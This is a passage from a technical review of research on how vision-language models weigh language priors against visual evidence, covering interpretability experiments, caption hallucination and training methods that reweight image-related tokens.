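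Even if the true figures are lower, tuning should correct a model's acceptance of false premises more easily than its reliance on priors. A developer can write a question with a false premise about any photograph, but teaching a model to overrule its expectations requires images in which the usual answer is wrong. Ordinary collections such as COCO contain few five-legged dogs or eight-propeller drones, so a model tuned on these collections can nearly always give the usual answer and be right.

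## How prior and image compete when the model answers

A model can correctly report an exception that was rare in its training data if the visual evidence outweighs its prior. The language backbone is a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and each layer updates a vector, called the hidden state, for every token. The visual tokens carry the evidence at first, but the model predicts its answer from the hidden state of the last token in the prompt, so attention has to move the evidence there. Researchers have begun to trace where this happens and what determines whether the evidence outweighs the prior.

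### Hidden states with and without the image

Long and colleagues ran each question through a model twice, with and without its image, and compared the last token's hidden states after every layer. They measured distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two hidden-state vectors, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way. They then split the questions by whether adding the image changed the model's answer.

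In the early layers, the distance is about the same for both groups. From a certain layer onwards, it is clearly larger for the questions whose answer changed. Long and colleagues call this layer the visual integration point. All ten models had one, but its depth varied. It lies around layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and around layers 20 to 22 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B, but as early as layer 9 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The researchers chose these layers by eye. When they tried an automatic rule on three models, the layers it gave differed by up to four from the ones they had chosen.

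To score a single question, they average the distances d from the integration point, l*, to the last layer, L:

total visual integration = (d at layer l* + … + d at layer L) / (L − l* + 1)

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where l* is 18, the score is the mean of 11 distances. A low score should indicate strong reliance on the prior. On questions from VLind-Bench, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with whether the answer was correct. Averaging the distances over the layers before the integration point gave a correlation of only 0.15, and the amount of attention to the image gave 0.09.

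Sorting questions by the model's own answers guarantees some divergence, because a model can't give two different answers from the same final hidden state, so the informative part is where the divergence begins. As a check, Long and colleagues paired common-sense questions that need no picture with random photographs. Scores were much lower on these than on ordinary visual questions, although the two sets also differ in format and length.

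The correlation with correctness has a similar weakness. For this test, the researchers turned the VLind-Bench items into yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always "yes", such as whether the Statue of Liberty is holding a sword. A model that says "no" without the image can be right only if it changes its answer when given the image, so the score may partly predict whether the answer changes rather than how well the model uses the image. This can't fully explain the correlation, because the difference between the model's final outputs with and without the image had a correlation of only 0.30 with correctness.

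A high score also doesn't mean that the model has used the image well. When Long and colleagues increased Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention to the image, the hidden states moved much further apart, raising the average score from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0 to 52.3 per cent.

Across checkpoints saved during LLaVA-1.5's visual instruction tuning, the integration point stayed near layer 12 while the score on ViLP's unusual images kept rising. Tuning therefore seems to increase the image's effect inside the network without changing the layer where that effect begins. This is compatible with Chen and Li's finding that tuning also makes answers easier to predict from text, because the image and the text can both gain influence.

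### Clarity and the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell varied the image by degrees in eleven open models to see how each model weighs it, since withholding the image shows only whether it matters. Their main test uses strange scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, and asks the model to complete a statement about each. They counted only cases where the model favours the expected answer ("parrot") without the image, which left about 400 per model. When shown clean images, the models gave the answer that the picture supports ("eagle") in 64 to 82 per cent of these cases.

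The researchers blurred the images or added noise, and measured the strength of the prior as the model's preference for the expected answer without the image. They express this preference in logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. A lead of one logit means that one answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. They then fitted this formula:

log odds that the image wins = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the prior) + c

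For blurred images, clarity is 1/(1 + r²), where r is the blur radius in pixels, and noisy images have a similar expression. The strength of the prior is measured relative to the model's average, c is a constant, and a and b are the weights of the two cues.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, b is 0.22 and the answer follows the image 73.4 per cent of the time, or odds of 2.76 to 1. Making the prior one logit stronger multiplies these odds by e^(−0.22), or 0.80, which lowers them to 2.21 to 1, or about 69 per cent. A one-pixel blur should have almost the same effect, since it halves the clarity and a is 0.31.

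The formula predicts the direction of these effects better than their size. A one-pixel blur lowered the measured win rate by less than a percentage point. At a radius of eight pixels, the formula predicts a win rate of about 43 per cent, but the measured rate was 35.7 per cent.

The weight of 0.22 also comes from comparing different pictures. When the researchers changed the prior for the same picture by adding a phrase to the statement, the effect was 1.7 to 3 times as large in the three LLaVA-type models. With an effect that large, a prior one logit stronger would lower LLaVA-1.5's win rate to between 59 and 66 per cent.

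The strength of the prior and the clarity of the image act almost independently. In the seven models tested with blur at a fixed input size, the strongest blur lowered the win rate by 20 to 48 points whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. The size at which the researchers applied the blur mattered, because several models shrink every picture before processing it, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. In LLaVA-1.5, the weight for clarity dropped from 0.31 to 0.06 when the researchers blurred the full-size image.

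Gemma 3 12B was the only model without a reliable effect of the prior, and its prior weight of 0.09 may be zero. The formula predicts individual cases poorly because the two cues explain at most a tenth of the variation between cases. Given one case where the model's answer followed the image and one where it did not, the formula identifies which is which 60 to 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most of the variation therefore comes from something else, perhaps how easily the model recognises the object.

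Results from ten models give no sign that they exaggerate their priors. Under Bayes' rule, if the visual evidence is equally strong in every case, each extra logit of prior should add one logit to the final preference. It added 0.66 in LLaVA-1.5 and between 0.57 and 0.88 across the ten models. Noise in the measurement of the prior would lower these figures, so the true ones may be closer to 1. If the pictures are clear, the models more likely err by giving the visual evidence too little weight.

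### The object that contradicts the prior

Most of the visual evidence comes from the object that contradicts the prior, such as the eagle. Vankadaru and DuTell used a segmentation program to find this object, then edited either the object or everything else. Blurring the object lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 0.59 to 1.91 logits. In ten of the eleven models, blurring the object, adding noise to it or removing its colour each lowered this preference more than doing the same to the rest of the picture. Removing the colour from an equally large area elsewhere changed the preference by at most 0.13 logits.

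The researchers predicted that sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast would increase the image's win rate, but in nine models the rate changed by between −4.5 and +0.8 points. Making the object clearer helped only when the image was degraded. When the whole picture was heavily blurred, restoring just the object raised the win rate by 10 to 35 points.

In Vankadaru and DuTell's test, cropping the picture to the object lowered the image's win rate in eight of nine models. Cropping corrected 12 to 29 per cent of the answers that had followed the prior and spoiled 7 to 19 per cent of those that had followed the image. Most answers followed the image at the start, so the losses outnumbered the gains. This need not contradict VLMBias, where removing the background more than doubled accuracy. Most answers there were wrong at the start, so the same rates of gain and loss would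 raise accuracy considerably.

### Where the evidence reaches the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching to follow the evidence through the network. They ran a model on the colour picture and, in one group of layers, replaced some of its hidden states with those from a black-and-white copy. If this reproduced the drop in preference that the black-and-white picture causes, the replaced states must have carried the missing evidence. They did this separately for the visual tokens and the last token, in eight successive groups of layers.

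In the first group of LLaVA-1.5's layers, replacing the visual tokens reproduced the whole effect and replacing the last token reproduced none. By the sixth group, replacing the visual tokens reproduced 45 per cent of the effect and replacing the last token 71 per cent. In the last group, the shares were 7 and 98 per cent. The two replacements reproduced equal shares 58 per cent of the way through the network. Across the eleven models, this point lies between 53 and 74 per cent of the way through.

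The crossings come later than Long and colleagues' integration points. In LLaVA-1.5, the integration point is 28 per cent of the way through the model and the crossing is at 58 per cent. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they are at 64 and 73 per cent. This is probably because the integration point is where the image first shows clearly at the last token, while the crossing is where most of the evidence has arrived.

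Attention layers contain many parallel units called heads, and a few of these pass the evidence on to the answer. Vankadaru and DuTell used half of their cases to find the 20 heads that contributed most in each model, and the other half to test them. In seven of the eight architectures, replacing the output of these heads with its average reversed 4 to 25 per cent of the cases in which the answer had followed the image rather than the prior. Doing the same to random sets of heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5 per cent. In Gemma 3, this selection method found no heads that mattered, but another method did.

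Strengthening the heads was less effective than this suggests. When the researchers tripled the heads' deviation from their average output, the models corrected 12 to 33 per cent of the cases in which they had followed the prior over the image. These percentages come from small numbers of cases, such as 5 of 40 in InstructBLIP and 20 of 61 in Emu3. The researchers also selected the heads using images from the same collection as the test. On ViLP, the heads did better than every random set in only five of nine models, and strengthening them made the models get some cases wrong in which they had previously followed the image.

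The evidence takes much the same route through the model whether the image agrees or conflicts with the prior. The same process produces both these errors and the correct answers, so there is probably no separate mechanism for overriding images that a developer could switch off. Interventions can also just shift the balance between prior and image. On pairs of ordinary photographs, pushing three LLaVA-type models away from the answer they gave without an image raised accuracy by 3 to 14 points where that answer was wrong and lowered it by 3 to 12 points where it was right. Overall, the models did slightly worse.

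Vankadaru and DuTell set criteria in advance for 19 tests. Two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results and three could not be completed. The best-supported findings are the location of the evidence and the importance of the contradicting object. The heads are at most a partial explanation, since strengthening them left two-thirds or more of the overridden cases wrong.

### Architectures and training stages

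If adding image input to an already trained language model caused the problem, models with a different design might avoid it. Fuyu has no vision encoder and feeds image patches almost directly into the backbone. Emu3 turns images into tokens from the same vocabulary as its words. The table compares them with seven other models from the study.

| Model | How the image enters | Image wins (%) | Prior weight | Crossing depth (%) | Overridden cases recovered (%) |
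|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Encoder and small connector | 73.4 | 0.22 | 58 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Encoder and small connector | 79.8 | 0.14 | 73 | 14.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | Encoder, condensed to 32 tokens | 78.7 | 0.18 | 55 | 12.5 |
| Idefics2-8B | Encoder, condensed to 64 tokens | 81.6 | 0.19 | 57 | 12.9 |
| LFM2-VL-3B | Encoder, mostly convolutional backbone | 77.1 | 0.19 | 66 | 14.6 |
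| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | Extra attention layers | 74.5 | 0.24 | 53 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Encoder, condensed to 256 tokens | 80.6 | 0.09 | 59 | 15.8 |
| Fuyu-8B | Raw patches | 67.5 | 0.24 | 74 | 18.1 |
| Emu3-Chat | Tokens in the text vocabulary | 64.1 | 0.23 | 68 | 32.8 |

Fuyu and Emu3 have the lowest win rates in the table and some of the highest prior weights. But Vankadaru and DuTell grouped the models by how images enter the network, not by when they entered training, so these figures don't test whether early fusion helps. The nine models also differ in age, size and training data, and the prior weights varied about as much between random subsets of the cases as between models.

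Comparing successive versions of one model removes most of those differences. Vankadaru and DuTell tested four stages of InternVL3.5-8B, including one after preference tuning, and two stages of Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B. They also tested the standard and "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. The last column gives the image's win rate under the strongest blur.

| Version | Image wins (%) | Clarity weight | Prior weight | Image wins when blurred (%) |
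|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, pretrained | 76.0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 62.2 |
| InternVL3.5, instruction-tuned | 73.9 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3.5, preference-tuned | 74.6 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 63.4 |
| InternVL3.5, final | 75.2 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 63.6 |
| MiMo-VL, supervised tuning | 77.4 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 54.1 |
| MiMo-VL, reinforcement learning | 77.9 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, standard | 81.5 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 70.9 |
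| Qwen3-VL, thinking | 78.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 65.0 |

The weights did not move steadily in one direction during training, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The prior weight in InternVL3.5 fell from 0.29 to 0.17 and then rose to 0.23, but the margins of error overlap throughout. With about 400 cases, differences of two or three points in the win rate could easily be due to chance. Later training therefore made little measurable difference to how these models resolve conflicts between prior and image. The earliest version of InternVL3.5 could already process images, so the comparison can't show how the first training on images changed the text-only backbone.

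Image clarity still affects recent commercial models, but their answers follow the image much more often. Vankadaru and DuTell tested three of them in November 2026, on about 300 scenes each. Answers followed the image 90.1 per cent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, 92.0 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 95.1 with Gemini 4 Argon. Under heavy blur, the rates fell to 76.1, 84.2 and 90.8 per cent.

These rates leave out the 10 to 12 per cent of replies that matched neither expected answer. Counting them as failures would lower the rates for clean images to roughly 79 to 86 per cent. The commercial models also wrote their own one-word answers, while the open models only ranked given answers, so the two groups' rates are not directly comparable.

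The evidence that the prior matters is weaker for the commercial models. Its weight was clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 0.13. But the researchers had to estimate the strength of the prior from the open models' average, which may not match the commercial models' own priors. When they used Gemini's own probabilities, Gemini's prior weight was −0.05, effectively zero.

### Accepting two incompatible descriptions

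A model can detect the right object and still accept a wrong description of it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, examined this with captions that are missing a word. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model that relies on text is likely to fill in "volleyball".

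They divide the task into four stages and test the first three with yes-or-no questions:

1. The model identifies the evidence ("Is soccer being played in the image?").
2. It matches activities to people ("Are the women playing soccer?" and "Are the men playing volleyball?").
3. It rejects the misleading alternatives ("Are the women playing volleyball?" and "Are the men playing soccer?").
4. It completes the caption.

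The stages are a way to sort errors, and the network doesn't necessarily go through them in this order. Fang and colleagues took captions that a model completed wrongly without the picture. They compared the cases where the model kept its wrong word after seeing the picture with those where it corrected it. Each cell below gives the percentage that passed, first for the kept errors and then for the corrected ones.

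| Model | Evidence identified | Activities matched | Misleading alternatives rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9 / 98.7 | 87.5 / 94.4 | 16.1 / 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 64.1 / 78.2 | 74.4 / 89.4 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B | 86.4 / 93.9 | 88.6 / 95.8 | 25.0 / 52.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 8B | 83.8 / 95.4 | 83.8 / 97.5 | 29.7 / 61.1 |

The average gap is 9.8 points at the first stage, 10.7 at the second and 33.7 at the third. When Gemma kept its wrong word, it usually agreed that the women were playing soccer, but it also usually agreed that they were playing volleyball, which poor perception of the soccer game can't explain.

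The third stage may still reveal less than the gap suggests. In the example, the misleading alternative is the word the model wrongly chose, so the third-stage question nearly repeats the final one. A model that has just completed the caption with "volleyball" will probably also say yes when asked whether the women are playing volleyball. The correct answer is always "yes" at the first two stages and always "no" at the third, so a general tendency to agree would also lower the third score. That tendency could explain the low scores in both groups, but not easily the difference between them. The percentages are also consistent with groups of only 37 to 56 kept errors per model, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

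Fang and colleagues found that a model that passes all three stages usually completes the caption correctly, even against a strong prior. Accuracy was 90 to 96 per cent when the text alone made the wrong word at least 99 times as likely as the right one, and 93 to 98 per cent when the prior was weaker. All five models did slightly worse with the stronger prior, but the largest drop, in LLaVA-OneVision 1.5 4B, is based on few cases, with 1 error in 43 under the weaker prior and 10 in 99 under the stronger. Cases in which a model clearly identifies what the picture shows but still gives the wrong word seem fairly rare in this test.

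However, they can occur. The researchers reworded captions without changing what they described. For example, a mushroom that a woman "is holding up to" a girl became one she "is holding in front of" her. For each model, they collected 100 pairs in which the new wording weakened the prior and the model still passed the three stages. Such a change could alter the final word. The experiment does not show how often this happens, because the researchers selected these pairs. The new wording may also have affected the model in other ways.

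The caption could also help. Human annotators listed the visual details relevant to each missing word and marked which ones the caption already mentioned. Four of the five models were right more often when the caption covered more of these details. Text that only suggests what is typical pulls a model away from the image, but an accurate description of the image helps it answer correctly.

### The text a model has already written

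In a long answer, much of the text the model is conditioned on is its own, so the language prior changes as the answer grows. After "a table set with plates and glasses", a fork becomes more likely. That inference is reasonable if the plates are in the picture. If the model only guessed the plates, it will still use them to predict the fork, as though they were in the picture.

Chen and Li found far more hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's long descriptions than in its short ones. Two studies offer different explanations for such an increase.

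In *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the increase to growing reliance on the text already written. They compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's next-word probabilities with and without the image at each step of a caption, keeping the earlier words the same. The difference dropped sharply after about the first fifth of the caption. In 100 captions, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image was about ten times as high after that point as before it. Two methods that adjust the output probabilities, one of them a form of contrastive decoding, kept the image's influence higher but did not stop it from declining.

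The drop does not by itself show that the model is underusing the image. The first sentence of a caption describes the main contents, so even a perfect captioner would need the image less to predict what follows. Objects mentioned later are also likely to be smaller and harder to identify.

A second experiment by Liu and colleagues is more convincing. They asked the model to name any element of the image in one word or phrase, and checked the caption using the probability the model gave to each object. This probability was higher for a real object than for an invented one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the probability in the original caption. The model therefore had information about the image that its caption did not reflect.

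They used this check to discard doubtful sentences from three draft captions and had the model merge the rest. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.0 to 22.8 per cent in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 35.6 to 8.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Neither model needed further training. However, Qwen's captions also left out more real objects.

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that the extra hallucinations in longer responses come from a model's tendency to produce a complete and coherent description without repeating itself, rather than from length itself. Once the model has described everything it can recognise, it adds things that would fit. They tested this on 500 photographs with three older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4.

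The model's invented objects appeared earlier in the answer when less was left to describe. Cropping each photograph to about a third of its area had this effect, as did adding two sentences about the picture to the prompt and asking for other details. The more description the prompt included, the earlier the errors came.

The result for longer prompts fits both explanations, because the added sentences are also text that the model can rely on. The cropped photographs distinguish better between the two explanations, because cropping adds no text. The errors still came earlier in the answer, as expected if the model was running out of things to describe. But a cropped picture can also suggest objects just outside its frame, and Zheng and colleagues measured the errors' position relative to the length of the answer, which may have changed too.

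They also found that a model often invented the same objects when given different prompts for the same picture. Across five prompts, only about 30 per cent of the invented objects appeared in just one answer. The content of the picture must have led the model to invent many of them, such as forks when the picture shows a dining table.

The two explanations are compatible. A model could start to guess because it has few new things left to describe, and the text already written could determine what it guesses. An experimenter could separate these effects by keeping the amount of earlier text fixed and varying how many clearly visible objects it leaves out. If the errors depend mainly on accumulated text, the number of omitted objects should make little difference.

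### Reasoning before the answer

In VLMBias, longer written reasoning went with fewer of the wrong answers expected from the prior, although accuracy rose only up to a point. This suggests that adding a lot of text between the image and the answer does not always make the prior more likely to override the image.

Vankadaru and DuTell's comparisons show no large effect of reasoning training in either direction. Reinforcement learning left MiMo-VL's win rate and sensitivity to blur almost unchanged. Its prior weight rose from 0.29 to 0.38, but the margins of error overlap widely. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B did 3 points worse than the standard version on clean images and 6 points worse on blurred ones, and its prior weight was slightly lower. The two Qwen versions may differ in more than reasoning training, so this comparison is less controlled than the one between MiMo-VL before and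 after reinforcement learning.

These scores come from the probabilities that models gave to ready-made answers, so they show the effect of training rather than of written reasoning. To test the effect of reasoning, the researchers sampled 100 cases per model and compared the answers with reasoning on and off. The answer stayed the same in 92 to 96 per cent of the cases where both replies were usable. The final version of InternVL3.5 had only 59 such cases, partly because 19 per cent of its reasoning replies reached the length limit. The scenes in this test also require recognition more than counting, so reasoning may be of little use.

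Fang and colleagues' result on captions suggests that the effect of reasoning depends on what the model writes. Describing the relevant details would give the model accurate information to base its answer on. Naming a familiar subject first could mislead it, as seems to have happened when Qwen3.8-27B miscounted the rings on the Audi logo.

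## Training methods meant to correct the imbalance

A model often has the visual information it needs and still gives the answer its prior supports. Several research groups have tried to change training so that this information has more influence on the answer. Unlike early fusion, their methods keep the usual order of training on text first and adding images later. They change which words count in the loss, how the backbone has adapted to the captions, or which answers and pictures the model learns to compare.

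Each method is based on a hypothesis about what causes the imbalance. If language priors override visual evidence less often in a model trained with the method than in an otherwise identical model, that supports the hypothesis. However, most of the papers measure general accuracy or hallucination more thoroughly than they measure this override.

### Weighting the words that need the image

Much of a typical web caption is unrelated to the image. In *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked 100 captions by hand and found that only 31.3 per cent of the words related directly to the image. The rest included addresses, prices and stylistic filler. The ordinary loss weights all words equally, so part of the training goes towards predicting text that the image cannot help with.

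Their method, PRIOR, uses a second language model as a reference. They train the reference on captions without images and record the probability, p_ref, that it gives to each token. A token's weight is

wᵢ = (1 − p_ref(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))^α

with α normally set to 1. A token that the reference predicts easily gets a low weight. For a caption of k tokens, the vision-language model then trains on

loss = − Σᵢ (k × wᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ) × log π(tᵢ | v, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

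The division by the sum and the factor k keep the average weight at 1, so developers can reuse their existing learning rates.

PRIOR strengthens the ordinary loss's emphasis on poorly predicted tokens. The ordinary loss already gives a token predicted with probability 0.05 a gradient 19 times as large as one predicted with probability 0.95. If the reference model assigns the tokens the same two probabilities, PRIOR raises the ratio to 361. Scores fell when Chen and colleagues increased the emphasis further by raising α to 2 or 4.

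Visual Information Gain, or VIG, measures the image's contribution directly. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, define it as the logarithm of the model's perplexity without the image divided by its perplexity with the image. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so for an answer of T tokens this equals

VIG = (1/T) Σₜ [log π(yₜ | x, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

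Each term in the sum is the gain for one token. Lee and Hwang remove the image by blurring it until nothing is recognisable. They calculate the gains once, after alignment and before instruction tuning. They then keep the 70 per cent of examples with the highest VIG. Within those examples, they count only tokens whose gain is at least as high as the VIG of the lowest-ranked example they kept.

The table applies both measures to the caption "A green banana on a plate in Lima". All the probabilities are invented, and both methods use the same text-only ones.

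| Word | Probability from text alone | Probability with the image | PRIOR weight | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| green | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.30 | 3.00 |
| banana | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.26 | 2.77 |
| on | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| a | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| plate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.79 |
| in | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Lima | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.32 | 0.00 |

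For "green", the PRIOR weight before scaling is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. The eight unscaled weights add up to 6.02, so the final weight is 8 × 0.98 / 6.02 = 1.30. The gain is log(0.40/0.02) = 3.00. The caption's VIG is the average of the last column, about 1.00.

"Lima" gets the highest PRIOR weight, although nothing in the picture shows the city. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In a caption about a vase, their method gave the artisan's first name an unscaled weight of 0.98 and "ceramic" only 0.55. VIG avoids the mistake because the image does not make "Lima" any easier to predict.

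However, VIG can discard the examples that would teach a model to rely on the image over its prior. Suppose a model that has completed only the alignment stage gives "green" a probability of 0.10 when asked the colour of an unnamed fruit. When shown a picture of a green banana, it recognises the banana and lowers the probability of "green" to 0.06. The gain is log(0.06/0.10), or −0.51, so the example would probably fall below the threshold. PRIOR would still give "green" a high weight. A low VIG can therefore mean that the image is unnecessary, that the text is false, or that the model has not yet learned to use the image.

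This ambiguity seems to affect Lee and Hwang's selection, which kept 98.4 per cent of the examples from OCR-VQA, which ask about text in pictures, but only 44.2 per cent of those from GQA. They interpret GQA as depending more on text. But GQA also tests visual reasoning, which a model trained only on captions may be bad at.

### What the weighting achieved

For the main PRIOR experiments, Chen and colleagues joined a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 backbone to a CLIP encoder and trained the connector on about 3 million captioned images. They trained the baseline on the same data with the ordinary loss. After another 20 steps of instruction tuning, PRIOR's scores on the six tests were on average 19 per cent higher than the baseline's, in relative terms. In a second design, with no separate vision encoder, PRIOR's gain was 8 per cent.

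The headline gain is large mostly because the models had received so little tuning. On MME's perception questions, PRIOR led by 341 points after 20 tuning steps (918 to 576), by 32 after 500 and by 91 after 1,000. The best of these scores was 1,038, while Chen and Li's ordinary LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 1,490 on MME. PRIOR kept its lead better on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. It led by 6.3 points after 20 steps and by 6.8 after 1,000 (77.1 to 70.3).

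Of these tests, POPE comes closest to measuring prior override, but its scores need careful interpretation. If they are F1 scores, the usual measure for POPE, a model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7. The ordinary models scored only slightly higher, and both versions without a vision encoder peaked at almost exactly 66.7. PRIOR may therefore have helped mainly by making the models less likely to answer "yes" to everything.

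The method also indirectly tests the supposed cause. In the design with an encoder, the backbone was frozen during PRIOR training, so its language prior could not change. The gain must have come from the connector supplying more useful visual information. Weighting tokens by word rarity or by CLIP's attention did worse on nearly every test, as did using a reference model not trained on captions. Text predictability therefore seems to be a good guide to which tokens help a connector learn, but the experiments did not include counterfactual images.

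Lee and Hwang compared VIG training with ordinary instruction tuning in four models. The two LLaVA-1.5 models and ShareGPT4V, a related model trained on better captions, used about 665,000 examples each, and Open-Qwen2VL used one million. In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary tuning and the second is for VIG.

| Model | Tokens in the loss (millions) | Accuracy with misleading text (%) | Hallucination on MMHalBench (%) | MMBench (%) |
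|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58.6 / 38.5 | 32.1 / 42.3 | 71.3 / 62.8 | 65.5 / 66.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 58.6 / 12.1 | 36.8 / 42.9 | 67.1 / 63.1 | 67.5 / 68.7 |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 60.3 / 39.2 | 30.5 / 39.3 | 71.0 / 66.1 | 65.9 / 67.8 |
| Open-Qwen2VL 2B | 4,100 / 2,420 | – | 64.3 / 62.6 | 78.6 / 79.7 |

The test with misleading text adds a false description to the prompt, so it measures whether a model follows the prompt rather than measuring the model's prior. VIG training produced a large gain on that test without lowering accuracy on the same kind of question without the false text. On questions without it, LLaVA-1.5 7B scored 77.9 per cent after ordinary tuning and 78.2 after VIG training.

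Selecting examples helped less than selecting tokens. When Lee and Hwang trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on a random 70 per cent of the data, its MMBench score fell from 65.5 to 56.0. Selecting the same share by VIG gave 57.6, still far below the score with the full data set, although they write that selecting examples alone beat ordinary tuning on all four benchmarks in the comparison. Selecting tokens as well raised the score to 66.3.

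It is less clear why the choice of tokens helps. The threshold for the 7-billion-parameter model was −0.021, which would keep all eight words of the caption about the banana. Because this threshold is slightly negative, it mostly removes tokens that the image made harder to predict. Some of those are probably false details like those a text-only GPT-4 wrote into LLaVA's data, so the benefit may come more from cleaner answers than from a focus on visual words. The threshold for the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.046, which would keep only "green", "banana", "on" and "plate". That model also improved, with about a fifth of the usual tokens, which better fits the original explanation that focusing on visual words helps.

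### Learning the style before the content

*Decoupled Proxy Alignment* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different cause, using "language prior" to mean a model's habits of wording as well as its knowledge. A chat model may describe a scene very differently from the detailed captions it is trained on. The model can then lower its training loss by learning the captions' style, which leaves less of the learning signal for matching words to images.

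This can happen even while the backbone is frozen. The connector's output enters the backbone in the same sequence as the words of the prompt, so it can act like an instruction to write in a certain style. This makes phrases such as "captures a lively scene" more likely, which lowers the loss without improving how the connector represents the picture.

Their first evidence for the conflict is that Qwen2.5-7B unexpectedly did slightly worse after alignment on ShareGPT4V's long GPT-4 captions than on the short web captions used for LLaVA-1.5. It averaged 49.0 with the long captions and 49.9 with the short ones over eight benchmarks. In a sample of 100 captions, the loss on visually relevant words rose after training on the long captions and fell after training on the short ones. Vicuna, an older backbone, benefited from the long captions.

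The result does not generalise far. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2.4 points from the same long captions, and Gemma 2 9B gained 2.1. Qwen2.5 itself scored 52.4 with PixMo-Cap, another set of detailed captions. If wording were the main obstacle, more of these combinations would probably have performed poorly.

The proposed remedy has three stages:

1. Train a copy of the backbone on the captions alone, without images. This copy is the proxy. The researchers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so that the proxy picks up the style without losing much else.
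2. Freeze the proxy, attach the vision encoder and train the connector on the captions with their images. Because the proxy already writes in the right style, the connector has less to gain from imitating it.
3. Replace the proxy with the original backbone, keep the trained connector, and carry out visual instruction tuning.

The method also reweights tokens in the second and third stages. A token's weight depends on its probability with the image minus its probability without it, limited to between 0.05 and 0.5 and smoothed over neighbouring tokens. In the invented caption, "green" would get 0.40 − 0.02, or 0.38, and "Lima" would get the minimum of 0.05. Scaling the weights to average 1 turns these into 1.76 and 0.23 before smoothing. This weighting avoids PRIOR's error with place names, and the minimum lets every token contribute.

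Tan and colleagues tested three backbones (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) with three sets of captions each, then gave all nine models the same instruction tuning on Cambrian-1 data. All nine averaged higher over the eight benchmarks than with the ordinary two-stage recipe, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. The extra stage and the second calculation for each token increased training time by about a third.

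Separating the two parts of the method gives a better test of the supposed cause. These are averages for Qwen2.5-7B with the long captions:

| Training | General benchmarks | Vision-centric benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.3 | 43.8 |
| With the proxy only | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| With token weights only | 55.7 | 47.2 |
| With both | 55.8 | 47.6 |

The proxy helps alone, so style probably interferes with alignment somewhat. But combining it with token weighting adds only 0.1 and 0.4 points over weighting alone. The two parts seem to correct much the same problem, and weighting corrects more of it, perhaps because weighting continues during instruction tuning.

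When Tan and colleagues lowered the minimum weight from 0.05 to 0, Qwen2.5-7B's MMBench score dropped from 75.8 to 67.8. This is hard to reconcile with the result for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which improved even though VIG training gave four-fifths of its tokens no weight. The two experiments differ in data, backbones and ways of choosing tokens, and the Qwen experiment also used zero weights during alignment.

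None of the eight benchmarks measures prior override. NaturalBench comes closest, because it pairs each question with two ordinary photographs that have different answers, so a model that ignores the picture must get one of them wrong. NaturalBench scores improved in all nine cases, by 0.5 to 4.4 points. With larger backbones, general scores fell slightly, by 0.4 points at 14 billion parameters and 0.2 at 32 billion, while vision-centric scores rose by 3.0 and 1.7 points.

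### The same answer with a worse picture

Preference tuning can also target the image. In ordinary DPO, a model can sometimes tell the better answer from the worse one by their wording alone. Luo and colleagues designed Image-DPO to remove this shortcut by keeping the question and answer fixed and changing the picture. The loss is

loss = −log σ(α × (R_original − R_corrupted))

where R is, as before, the answer's gain in log-probability over the reference model. The loss falls as the answer becomes more likely with the original picture than with a corrupted one. (Luo and colleagues leave out the logarithms in the main statement of the formula, but their derivation includes them.) The formula closely resembles the contrastive loss that Chen and Li tried in instruction tuning, with a corrupted picture in place of a missing one.

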